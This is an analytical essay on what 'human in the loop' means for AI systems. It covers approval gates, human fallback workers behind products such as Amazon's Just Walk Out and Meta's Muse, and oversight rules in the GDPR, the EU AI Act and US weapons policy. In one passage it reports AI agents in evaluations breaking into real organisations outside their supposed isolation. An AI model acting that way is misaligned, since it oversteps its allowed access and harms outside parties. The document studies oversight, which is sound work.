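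The comparison looks different in dollars. If wrong refunds are the same size on average as the rest, $60 for small ones and $400 for large ones, the 100 cost the shop $12,800 a month. If training halves both kinds equally, the results are:

| | Wrong refunds prevented | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| Manager catches every wrong refund above $200 | 20 | $8,000 |
| Training halves the error rate | about 50 | about $6,400 |
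| Both | about 60 | about $10,400 |

A perfect manager prevents fewer mistakes than the training but saves more money, because the limit sends her the expensive ones. She would have to catch 16 of the 20 to save as much as the training. If she approves everything she sees, she saves nothing, while the training still saves $6,400.

With both in place, about 40 small wrong refunds would still go out each month. The manager could review every refund and stop any of them, but that would take about two full-time jobs. The shop could also keep improving the agent. If the error rate fell to 0.01 percent, the shop would pay about one wrong refund a month and might sensibly remove the approval gate. Training would then have made the manager's authority unnecessary without giving it to anyone else, and the shop could no longer say that a person approves its large refunds.

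### What testing can establish

Testing can also justify letting a system act without a person's approval. Drivers don't want an anti-lock brake that waits for permission, and engineers can show that the brake works by running it through the same emergency stop hundreds of times. The test results justify trusting the brake even if those engineers no longer work on it.

The shop could try to make the same case for its agent, but it would need many tests. Suppose the agent handles 300 invented complaints without a mistake. An agent with a 1 percent error rate, which would pay 100 wrong refunds a month, has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing the same. By the usual statistical standard, the perfect score only just rules out such an agent. To rule out one that would pay ten wrong refunds a month, the shop would need a perfect score on about 3,000 complaints. These figures also assume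 that the invented complaints resemble the real ones, including the fraudulent ones.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are especially hard to test in this way. Developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing a many-step task also costs much more than testing a single answer. They conclude that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it runs. The argument about testing is persuasive, but it shows only that tests will miss some failures, not that a person will catch them. Mitchell and colleagues themselves doubt that current agents give people much chance to do so.

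A test could have missed the Road Runner agent's failure. A test run before the agent found the corner of the screen would have shown a very low death rate. The agent was still learning then, and the shop could freeze its own agent after testing. But it can't freeze its customers, who may also look for ways to get more money.

People can let an agent make mistakes in a simulation because its actions aren't supposed to affect anything real, but that assumption has failed in at least two evaluations. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated agents in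 an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

People had set up these evaluations, but outsiders' safety depended on the tests being isolated, and the evaluators' involvement could not replace that isolation. An evaluator who studies the record of a test can improve the model or the next test, but if the agent has already reached a real organisation, only someone who could have stopped it at the time would have helped.

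## What the people behind AI products were doing

Someone outside a company usually can't answer the four questions about its workers. Customers see only the finished product, and they learn about the people behind it if the company discloses their work or a journalist uncovers it. Amazon has described such work as annotation, and the AI search company Perplexity has called it "human oversight". Customers can't tell from either description whether a person handled their own case.

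Suppose the shop's refund agent can't interpret a photograph of a broken kettle. It passes the complaint to a clerk, who studies the picture and works out the refund. She is a human fallback, a worker who completes a task that the AI system cannot complete, whether or not the customer knows. Like the manager who approves large refunds, she acts while a real customer is waiting, but she decides the refund herself instead of reviewing one that the agent has proposed.

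### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets people leave a shop without stopping at a till. In the original version, a shopper presents a means of payment at the entrance, takes things off the shelves and goes. Cameras and weight sensors record what happens, software works out who took what, and Amazon charges the shopper and sends a receipt. Amazon introduced it in 2016 at a convenience store in Seattle and extended it to its Amazon Fresh grocery stores in 2020, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board.)

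In May 2023 Theo Wayt reported on the system's troubles for the technology news site The Information. Wayt wrote that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling images and video to train the software and double-checking some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives the report's best-known figures, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon said the share of sales that needed human review had since declined.

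Few people took much notice until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the system from its US Fresh stores and the old figures spread along with the news. Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) quotes the Gizmodo sentence that went viral, which described 1,000 people in India "watching and labeling videos to ensure accurate checkouts". That sentence conflated labelling, which improves later receipts, with checking, which corrects current ones. Shibu's *Amazon Is Trading Its 'Just Walk Out' AI Technology For 'Smart' Carts* went further and called the workers off-site cashiers. Wayt, writing again in The Information, complained that online media had distorted his story as they spread it.

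Amazon replied in a blog post that reports of "human reviewers watching from afar" were untrue. It said the workers, whom it calls associates, label and annotate shopping data to improve the models. They "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", because the software generates the receipts automatically.

A shopper who had followed the news probably wanted to know whether a person had worked out the bill. Amazon's account of annotation explains only how the software learns, and the same employee could label video in the morning and settle doubtful bills in the afternoon. In its blog post, Amazon denies that associates generate receipts from live video, but this doesn't rule out their checking receipts from recordings. The receipt comes after the shopper has left, so someone who watches a recording ten minutes later can still decide what the shopper pays.

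Other statements from Amazon that month confirm that some of them did. Nathan Strauss, a spokesperson whom Shibu quotes, said the associates' primary role was annotation, but that employees also looked into "a small minority" of visits when the technology couldn't determine what a shopper had taken. Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* has a fuller version, in which associates "may also validate" visits when the software isn't completely confident. Jon Jenkins, the Amazon vice-president in charge of the product, told Axios that a team of "way less than 1,000" people helped make sure receipts were accurate in a small percentage of cases. In The Futurum Group's *Amazon Under Fire*, he said they used recorded clips.

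### Three jobs in one team

The most detailed account comes from Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, whom Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, interviewed for Fortune. Kumar described at least three jobs:

| What the staff did | What depended on it | Which sense fits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled video so that the software could learn | How accurate later receipts would be | Training |
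| Verified a visit when the software's confidence fell below a threshold | The receipt for that visit | Authority over one bill, though the work is human fallback |
| Checked a small sample of visits | Whether Amazon knew how often the software was wrong | Broad, and the closest of the three to oversight |

Kumar said the third job was needed because the system "can't audit itself". He said the staff who did the second job reviewed a very small percentage of videos as part of producing receipts, and that the vast majority of receipts went out automatically. He declined to give the percentage.

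He disputed the figure of 700 in 1,000. He said that when Amazon was building its large stores, staff tagged a significant portion of the early transactions to train the algorithms, but did this separately from producing receipts. He denied that the figure described receipts and thought it sounded high even for tagging.

Kumar's explanation is plausible. A new type of store would need a lot of labelled video, and Amazon could reasonably have set a target for reducing the amount, since labelling costs money too. But *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* says the workers also reviewed cases in which the system had failed. According to RetailWire's *Amazon Just Walk Out*, The Information also found that the reliance on reviewers often delayed customers' receipts. If a receipt was late because somebody had to look at the video first, that review was part of the sale. The 700 reviews may have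 included some done for labelling and some needed to complete a sale, but Amazon hasn't published separate numbers.

The figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales is also easy to misread. It could cover fewer than 700 sales if staff reviewed some more than once, but in Shibu's version 700 of every 1,000 sales had to go through human review. Amazon's side also overstated its case. In Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out*, Jenkins said that claims of extensive human intervention had "no factual basis". His further claim that small shops with similar layouts needed little or none was better supported. His colleague Kumar conceded that people had worked through a large share of the early transactions in big stores, whatever the purpose.

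The employees who verified doubtful visits come closest to the authority sense. If the receipt couldn't be issued until they had checked the visit, their contribution was necessary, which put them in the loop for that bill by Baum and Laux's definition. This shouldn't reassure shoppers much, since if the system made a mistake with confidence, such as charging a shopper for another person's item, other staff would have found it only if the visit was in the sample they checked.

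Amazon has closed most of the shops it built for Just Walk Out, but it still sells the system to other businesses, such as stadiums, hospitals and airport shops. VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail* reported that nearly all Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores would close, most of them by 1 February 2026. An undated Amazon product page, *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?*, puts the number of locations run by other businesses at more than 375. In late September 2026, VendingMarketWatch reported a new installation on a college campus in Washington state.

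People may now do much less of the work. Amazon counted 36.7 million items in 17.7 million shopping sessions over a year, or about two items per session, which should be easier to track than a family's weekly groceries. Some sites also use radio tags instead of cameras, so there may be no video to review. Amazon says a new model introduced in 2024 made the system more accurate. Still, if staff checked only one session in 100, they would check 177,000 a year. The product page explains the system step by step but doesn't mention human review, so readers can't tell from it whether staff still check sessions.

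### A person makes the phone call

In September 2026 Meta announced that Muse, its new AI agent, could phone US businesses for its users, for example to book a haircut or ask whether a shop had something in stock. According to a post to employees, Muse could now also hand a request to "a trained human agent", who would place the call and see it through. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the post, and The Business Times carries a Reuters report on the same test, *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. The word "agent" probably added to the confusion, since it described both the software and the person in a call centre who stood in for it.

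Meta had switched the feature on for half of its employees, who could opt out by joining a group, according to the Reuters report. One reason for the feature was that the people who answered Muse's calls didn't always want to talk to software. An employee said that his insurance company kept hanging up on Muse when it heard that the caller was an AI. A vice-president in the unit responsible wrote that human callers could raise the success rate in some tests to between 95 and 98 percent, compared with a "lower percentage" for the AI. She didn't say how much lower, so we can't tell how much of the work Muse could do unaided.

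Employees objected, mostly over privacy. Koebler reports that one tester learned only after the call that the caller was human, and worried about information they had shared when they thought it was an AI. Others thought customers would conclude that Meta's AI wasn't good enough. The vice-president admitted that it had been "a miss" to begin without proper disclosures, and said Meta had rolled the feature back for now. Meta's spokesperson, however, told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to gather feedback before any public release.

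Koebler presents the calling feature as people in a call centre doing what a company says its AI does, although he writes that it isn't clear how often a human takes a call. Reuters describes contractors handling some of the calls. Muse's ordinary calling feature was already in a public beta, but the documented test of human callers involved Meta's staff. Neither report shows that a member of the public asked Muse to make a call and got a person without knowing it.

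The callers don't fit any of the three narrower senses well. Nobody describes them as labelling data, although Meta could presumably train Muse on their transcripts. Employees were testing a product, but the businesses that answered were real, so it wasn't a simulation. The callers did act at runtime, and a call that Muse had handed over could not go ahead without them. But they carried out tasks Muse gave them rather than approving or rejecting its decisions, which is closer to the software directing the person.

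An employee asked Muse to negotiate his bill with an internet provider. When he read the transcript, he found that the human caller had made a racist reference. He reported it, and the vice-president promised that the caller would not work on Meta's projects again. In this case the user was reviewing a person's work, and he did so too late to change anything about the call.

Meta had tried something similar about ten years earlier with M, a digital assistant in Messenger. According to The Business Times, media reports later estimated that people had carried out around 70 percent of M's tasks.

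### Google Duplex and its operators

Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* summarises Google's research paper on Duplex, an earlier system for booking tables and appointments by phone. Duplex could complete most of its tasks alone, and Google designed it to recognise when it couldn't and signal a human operator. When Google extended Duplex to a new kind of task, experienced operators also supervised it in real time until it reached the required quality.

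Shivam also cites a figure that Google gave The New York Times in 2019, when people were making about one Duplex call in four from the start. Of the calls that the AI started, 15 percent needed a person to intervene. Out of 100 calls, the figures work out like this:

| Who handled the call | Calls out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A person from the start | 25 |
| The AI, with a person intervening | about 11 |
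| The AI alone | about 64 |

A person therefore took part in about 36 of every 100 calls, far more than a reader would guess from the 15 percent alone. Google's statement that Duplex completed most tasks by itself was still true. Both figures came from Google, and Shivam took them from other news reports. They describe the system in 2019, so they aren't evidence about its more recent performance.

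Only one of these arrangements is clearly oversight. The operators who supervised new kinds of task listened to the AI as it worked and could step in if it went wrong, so they were on the loop. A person who started a call wasn't supervising, because the AI hadn't done anything yet. The calls with an intervention are harder to classify, since they could include some where Duplex requested help and others where an operator decided to step in.

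Koebler places the Muse test in a long tradition of companies presenting a product as AI when people do some or all of the work. M, Duplex and Just Walk Out show that customers can be mistaken about who is doing the work, and that companies' descriptions don't always correct the mistake. These cases don't establish how common this is, since reporters covered them because people were involved, and a product that works as described is less newsworthy. Nobody has counted the people behind each product in a random sample of AI products.

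### Who decides that a person is needed

Fallback can resemble oversight. A worker who takes over a difficult case prevents mistakes, and may do so more reliably than a tired manager at an approval gate. Someone who makes a phone call for Muse might notice that the request makes no sense, or refuse to read out a customer's card number. An operator who took over when Duplex started to book the wrong day would have stopped a particular action, and the ability to do that was the strongest point in favour of the authority sense.

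It matters whether the operator or the AI triggers the operator's involvement. An operator who listens to the call and chooses to step in is overseeing the AI. If the AI hands over the call instead, the operator learns only about the problems the AI has detected. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 phone calls for customers. It passes 200 difficult ones to people, who complete them all correctly, and finishes the other 800 itself, with undetected errors in 40 of them. The company could truthfully say that people handled 20 percent of calls, even though nobody had looked at any of the 40 that went wrong.

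If the same workers reviewed 200 of the agent's 800 calls at random, they could expect to find about ten of the mistakes. They might correct some of these, and they would know roughly how many more there were. The agent would then need some other way to deal with the 200 calls it couldn't manage. Kumar's sample of visits therefore resembles oversight more than the verification of doubtful receipts does, although the same people may have looked at the same kind of video for both.

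The two jobs also reward different behaviour. Meta's vice-president judged human callers by how many calls they completed, which is a sensible measure for a fallback. A reviewer judged that way would have a reason to approve everything. A good reviewer sometimes leaves a task undone, for instance by refusing to let an agent cancel an insurance policy until someone has checked that the customer meant it.

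Fallback can even make oversight harder. If people quietly complete the calls that Muse can't, customers see nearly all of their calls succeed and may trust the AI with more important ones. Meta would have known which calls a person made, but customers would not. The company can avoid this problem by telling the customer each time a person takes over, which is roughly what the Meta employees were asking for.

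### Checking what a company promises

Perplexity described people's role in its shopping feature as "oversight", the word a customer would hope to hear. The feature, launched in November 2024, bought things from other retailers on a user's behalf. Shivam recounts that the technology site TechCrunch tried to buy toothpaste with it. The first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. A spokesperson said there was "human oversight providing occasional support", to make sure that purchases went through on time and that the system didn't buy the wrong product.

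Someone who gets a delayed order moving again is a fallback, while someone who checks an order before it goes out, and can stop it if the item is wrong, is an overseer. Perplexity didn't disclose how often people intervened, how much they did or whether they watched purchases as they happened, so a customer couldn't tell whether an order would have gone through without a worker. Perplexity didn't claim that a person approves each purchase, and its description, which may have been accurate, doesn't support that claim.

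OpenAI handled the problem differently in Operator, an agent it introduced in 2025 to fill in forms and order groceries through a web browser. Shivam reports that Operator could hand control back to the user when it met a challenge it couldn't resolve. This was also human fallback, but the customer finished the task, so the customer knew a person was involved and no contractor had to see the shopping list. OpenAI's safety framework separately used what the company called human-in-the-loop safeguards for riskier actions. A user who took over a form because the agent was stuck was helping it finish, whereas a user who had to confirm an order before it was placed could stop it. An agent that reliably hands back control when it is stuck doesn't necessarily ask for confirmation before making a purchase.

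LangChain's promise is better supported. The company calls its approval feature "human-in-the-loop", and the gate described in its documentation fits the authority sense because the action waits until someone answers. A developer at the shop could check this by setting a fixed $200 limit, having the agent propose a $480 refund in a test account and leaving the request unanswered. If the refund hasn't gone out by the next morning, the gate works for that action. LangChain sells only the software, though, so its promise doesn't extend to the shop's customers. The shop still has to choose which actions wait and employ someone to answer the requests.

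## What laws and guidelines ask for: presence, participation or authority

Companies can usually decide which of an AI system's actions have to wait for a person, but sometimes a law or an official policy limits that choice. People often describe such rules as requiring a human in the loop, though the actual wording tends to be different. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts certain decisions made without a person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop certain systems. A US Defense Department directive calls for human judgement over the use of force. A claims handler who clicks "approve" without reading might satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14.

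### The expert group's labels

The phrase does appear in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An expert group wrote them for the Commission, and they aren't legally binding. One of their requirements is human agency and oversight, and the group names three approaches to oversight, which it defines by what a person is able to do:

- A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
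- A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation.
- A human in command can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

A person who is able to intervene doesn't have to. By the test of gates and switches, someone is in the loop only if nothing can happen without them, but the expert group's wording also covers someone who could step in each time and never does. The two sets of labels therefore sort the online shop's staff differently:

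| Person | Expert group's label | Gate-and-switch label |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who must approve each refund above $200 | In the loop for those refunds | In the loop for those refunds |
| Supervisor who can cancel any small refund before the money leaves | In the loop for small refunds | On the loop |
| Engineer who helped design the agent and now monitors it | On the loop | On the loop if the engineer can still correct it |
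| Director who decides which complaints the agent may handle | In command | On the loop if the director can revise the decision after seeing results |

The shop could cite the guidelines and truthfully call the supervisor a human in the loop, but a customer would be wrong to conclude that somebody approves each refund.

The expert group's definition of "on the loop" also mixes development with runtime. An engineer who rewrote the agent's instructions before launch and a supervisor who watches it pay refunds afterwards could both be described as "on the loop", although they can change different things. A company might even cite the engineer's work as oversight after everyone had stopped watching the agent. Elsewhere the group is more careful and treats testing as a way to compensate for missing oversight, without calling it oversight. It says that, other things being equal, the less oversight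 people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

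Human involvement can therefore matter when a decision is made and when it is reviewed. Suppose the insurer's software refuses a flood claim and sends the letter itself. Article 22 probably applies, because the refusal affects the customer's rights under the policy. If the insurer relies on the contract exception, the customer can ask for a person to review the claim, but only after the refusal. If a claims handler had studied the file and decided the claim with the software's advice, the decision wouldn't have been solely automated, and the customer couldn't have used Article 22 to demand a review by another person.

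Whether a decision counts as automated can depend on which step is treated as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses a person's data to calculate how likely they are to meet their payment obligations, and sells the score to lenders. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-634/21. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, perhaps neither company would have owed the applicant an explanation, since SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

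So having a bank employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. Baum and Laux mention the judgment when they discuss whether a score or a recommendation counts as a decision, and their method of separating one decision from another helps explain the judgment. The court concentrated on the score, which is produced with nobody in the loop, even though the employee may be in the loop for the loan.

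It didn't set a number for "strongly". If the insurer's handlers refuse 98 of every 100 claims that a fraud score flags, the score may be settling most of them, or careful handlers may be agreeing with it because it is right. To tell which, a regulator would have to know what else the handlers read and whether they would refuse claims that the score had wrongly flagged.

### What Article 14 requires

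The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), devotes an article to human oversight. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The article does not use the phrase "human in the loop".

An example is software that sets life insurance premiums, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An underwriter might have the job of overseeing it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable her:

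- to understand what the software can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions
- to stay aware that she may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- to interpret its output correctly
- to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- to intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

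The fourth ability gives the underwriter authority over one customer's premium, and the fifth gives her authority over the running system. Both resemble the expert group's human in command at least as much as its human in the loop. The other senses of the phrase don't satisfy Article 14 on their own. If the underwriter can't override a premium once real customers are applying, it isn't enough that people labelled the software's training data or that she spent a month with it in a simulator.

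The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must make oversight possible by building features into the software and specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An insurer would not meet this duty if it gave the underwriter an override button but forbade her to use it.

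Article 14 also requires human approval before action in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But this rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology, so the article's strictest requirement for human approval may not cover the uses where it matters most.

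None of this is in force yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. They will apply only to high-risk systems. The insurance entry in Annex III concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so software that handles claims for burst pipes may well fall outside it, and the shop's refund agent almost certainly does.

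Writers apply the phrase to the Act anyway. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, presents a "human in the loop" with competence, training and authority as a crucial part of the Act, which is a fairly close summary of Articles 14 and 26. But McClune illustrates the job with contractors who grade answers to users' prompts for OpenAI and so teach its models how to respond. Those contractors are humans in the loop in the training sense, so the example explains little about the person the Act describes.

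### Presence against effectiveness

Baum and Laux argue that the two European provisions call for people in structurally different roles. The wording of Article 22 suggests someone in the loop, because it matters whether a person was part of the decision. Under Article 14, it matters whether a person can correct the system, which they regard as a demanding form of being on the loop. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, is in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene if necessary, and does so in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates.

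A person on the loop may protect the public better than a person in it. Suppose one insurer makes a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal, at a pace that leaves no time to read the file. Another sends refusals out automatically, but a trained handler monitors them as they are prepared, knows the software's usual mistakes and can hold any letter. The clerk has no time to check for wrongful refusals, so the confirmation step doesn't stop them. The handler is checking for them, though many might still get through.

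They acknowledge that their reading of Article 22 rests on its wording, and the authorities who apply it have been stricter. Wilson and colleagues note that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office insists on "meaningful" human input. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Somebody who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, the refusal is still solely automated when the clerk clicks "confirm".

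The contrast is also imperfect because the rule on biometric matches puts two people in the loop. The warning about automation bias in Article 14 refers in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions people make. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from such a system and must choose the treatment is in the loop for that choice, and may also be the person assigned to oversee the system.

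Baum and Laux answer this by allowing one person to hold both roles. As a participant, the doctor makes the treatment decision, and as an overseer, she watches for signs that the software is going wrong. They think combining the roles causes problems, because someone who helps run a process has less distance from it and may miss its faults. They suggest, among other things, a second layer of independent oversight that looks for patterns across many decisions, and tools that show the doctor where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. So Article 14 doesn't exclude people in the loop, but it doesn't treat their presence as enough. This is a weaker claim than saying that oversight and participation are opposites, and it fits the text better.

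### Human judgement over the use of force

The central policy of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The press often describes this as a stricter rule, that a human must stay in the loop before a weapon fires. The 2012 edition, *DoDD 3000.09*, contained the same clause. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify it, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the new edition leaves "appropriate levels" undefined.

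In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that human judgement over the use of force means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily manual control of it. A commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy drones will be flying there for the next hour, and switch on a system that shoots them down without further orders. Because the system can't start without the commander, the commander is in the loop for its activation, but nobody is in the loop for individual shots.

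The directive clearly allows for some weapons to work this way, because it sets out how to get them approved. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. These officials are gates too, but for the weapon programme, and they give their approval years before the weapon selects a target.

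Some autonomous weapons are exempt even from this review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a base or ship by selecting and attacking objects, not people, while an operator supervises. It applies to incoming attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve too many threats at once. As with the anti-lock brake, waiting for a person to approve each action might make the response too late.

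One provision of the directive does return a decision to a person. It requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. This is closer to human fallback than to an approval gate on every attack, because the operator learns of a problem only if the weapon detects it.

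DoD Directive 3000.09 neither explicitly bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies, summarizes this correctly in *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

American military officials do use the phrase elsewhere, with yet another meaning. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an unpublished revision of the US doctrine on choosing targets. The revision describes present practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and describes future systems in which the AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. This definition depends on who starts the process, whereas a gate depends on who must agree before it finishes. If an AI system proposes a strike and an officer has to approve it,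 the officer is a gate, but the AI arguably initiated the action. Neither description clearly covers this arrangement, although it is what many people imagine when they hear that a human is in the loop.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The statement about autonomy is fairly definite about current systems, but the one about human involvement depends on which decisions are critical. Choosing whether to fire surely is. But software might first narrow thousands of possible targets to a list of 20, from which an officer approves one, and the official didn't say whether drawing up that list would count as a critical decision.

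The 2023 wording may soon change. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the more basic problem that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

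### What a nominal person can be worth

A rule that applies only to fully automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a person. Wilson and colleagues cite a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. They argue that this exclusion was an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop and do nothing more.

The incentive to add a nominal reviewer can be large because one costs so little. Suppose the insurer's software refuses 10,000 claims a year. A clerk who spends ten seconds confirming each refusal needs about 28 hours, which at $30 an hour costs roughly $830, or eight cents a refusal. If the clerk's confirmation were enough to take the refusals outside Article 22, the insurer would avoid a duty to 10,000 customers for that $830.

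People affected by decisions with some human involvement still have GDPR protection, contrary to what Wilson and colleagues suggest. They can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes in it corrected. But they may lose the extra protections for automated decisions, including the right to obtain human intervention and a guaranteed right to information about the logic involved. That loss matters to a customer who wants to know why the software refused a claim.

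The AI Act depends less on the word "solely", because a system that only advises people can be high-risk. But under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list isn't classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. A company might therefore still be tempted to describe software that largely determines the outcome as preparation for a human decision. As with SCHUFA's score, that description would be wrong if people simply adopted the result.

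### Whether the person improves the decision

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that an official must keep discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green compared what these policies expect of people with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them.

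Wilson and colleagues quote Green's complaint that oversight policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. He also argues that these policies can make matters worse by giving agencies a loophole to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. The official who approves a bad decision becomes the obvious person to blame, even though someone else bought the software. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that evidence supports its proposed form of oversight.

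Green read the texts of the 41 policies and drew on studies of other people in other settings. He didn't test the policies in operation, so his survey can't be used to measure how often a particular policy fails. It is stronger evidence that legislators wrote rules without checking whether anyone could carry them out.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, provide numbers. They combined 106 experimental studies, with 370 measured effects, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Their main measure was

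g = (C − B) / s

where C is the average performance of the combination, B is the average performance of whichever did better alone, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. (The full formula includes a small correction for sample size.) The average was −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores on a test of claims handling had a standard deviation of ten points, −0.23 would mean that handler and software together scored about two points below the better of the two.

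As Wilson and colleagues report, the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while people and AI did better together at creating things. The combination also tended to gain when people had been better than the AI alone and to lose when the AI had been better. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow, because the standard of comparison changes as well. With invented figures for 100 claims:

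| | Handler alone | Software alone | Together | Compared with the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak software | 80 right | 70 right | 84 right | 4 more |
| Strong software | 80 right | 90 right | 87 right | 3 fewer |

The better software turns a gain into a loss, yet the insurer gets three more claims right than before. The meta-analysis does challenge the idea that adding a person to a good system will automatically make its decisions more accurate.

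The laws also have purposes other than accuracy. A customer may want someone who can hear an explanation that the software didn't prompt for, or who can be held responsible for the answer. Article 14 also aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who slightly lowered average accuracy but prevented one disastrous error could be worth having. Experiments that mostly score ordinary cases provide little evidence about whether overseers prevent such errors.

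### Competence and the power to say no

Defenders of such laws can reply that the newer ones require more than a person's nominal presence, as in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulator's stricter reading into statute. Neither law defines "human in the loop".

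California's privacy regulator adopted more detailed rules on automated decisions in 2025. They count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The clerk with ten seconds per refusal would have the authority, at least on paper, but would not meet the review requirement. Under a rule like this, the insurer's software would still be making the decisions without human involvement, even after the insurer had spent its $830.

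This is a good answer to the complaint about loopholes but a weaker one to Green, because a competent person with full authority may still defer to the software, and a law can't remove that habit. It also gives regulators more to prove. An insurer's records might show how long the clerk spent on each refusal and how often she disagreed with the software, but not whether she read each file or just left it open.

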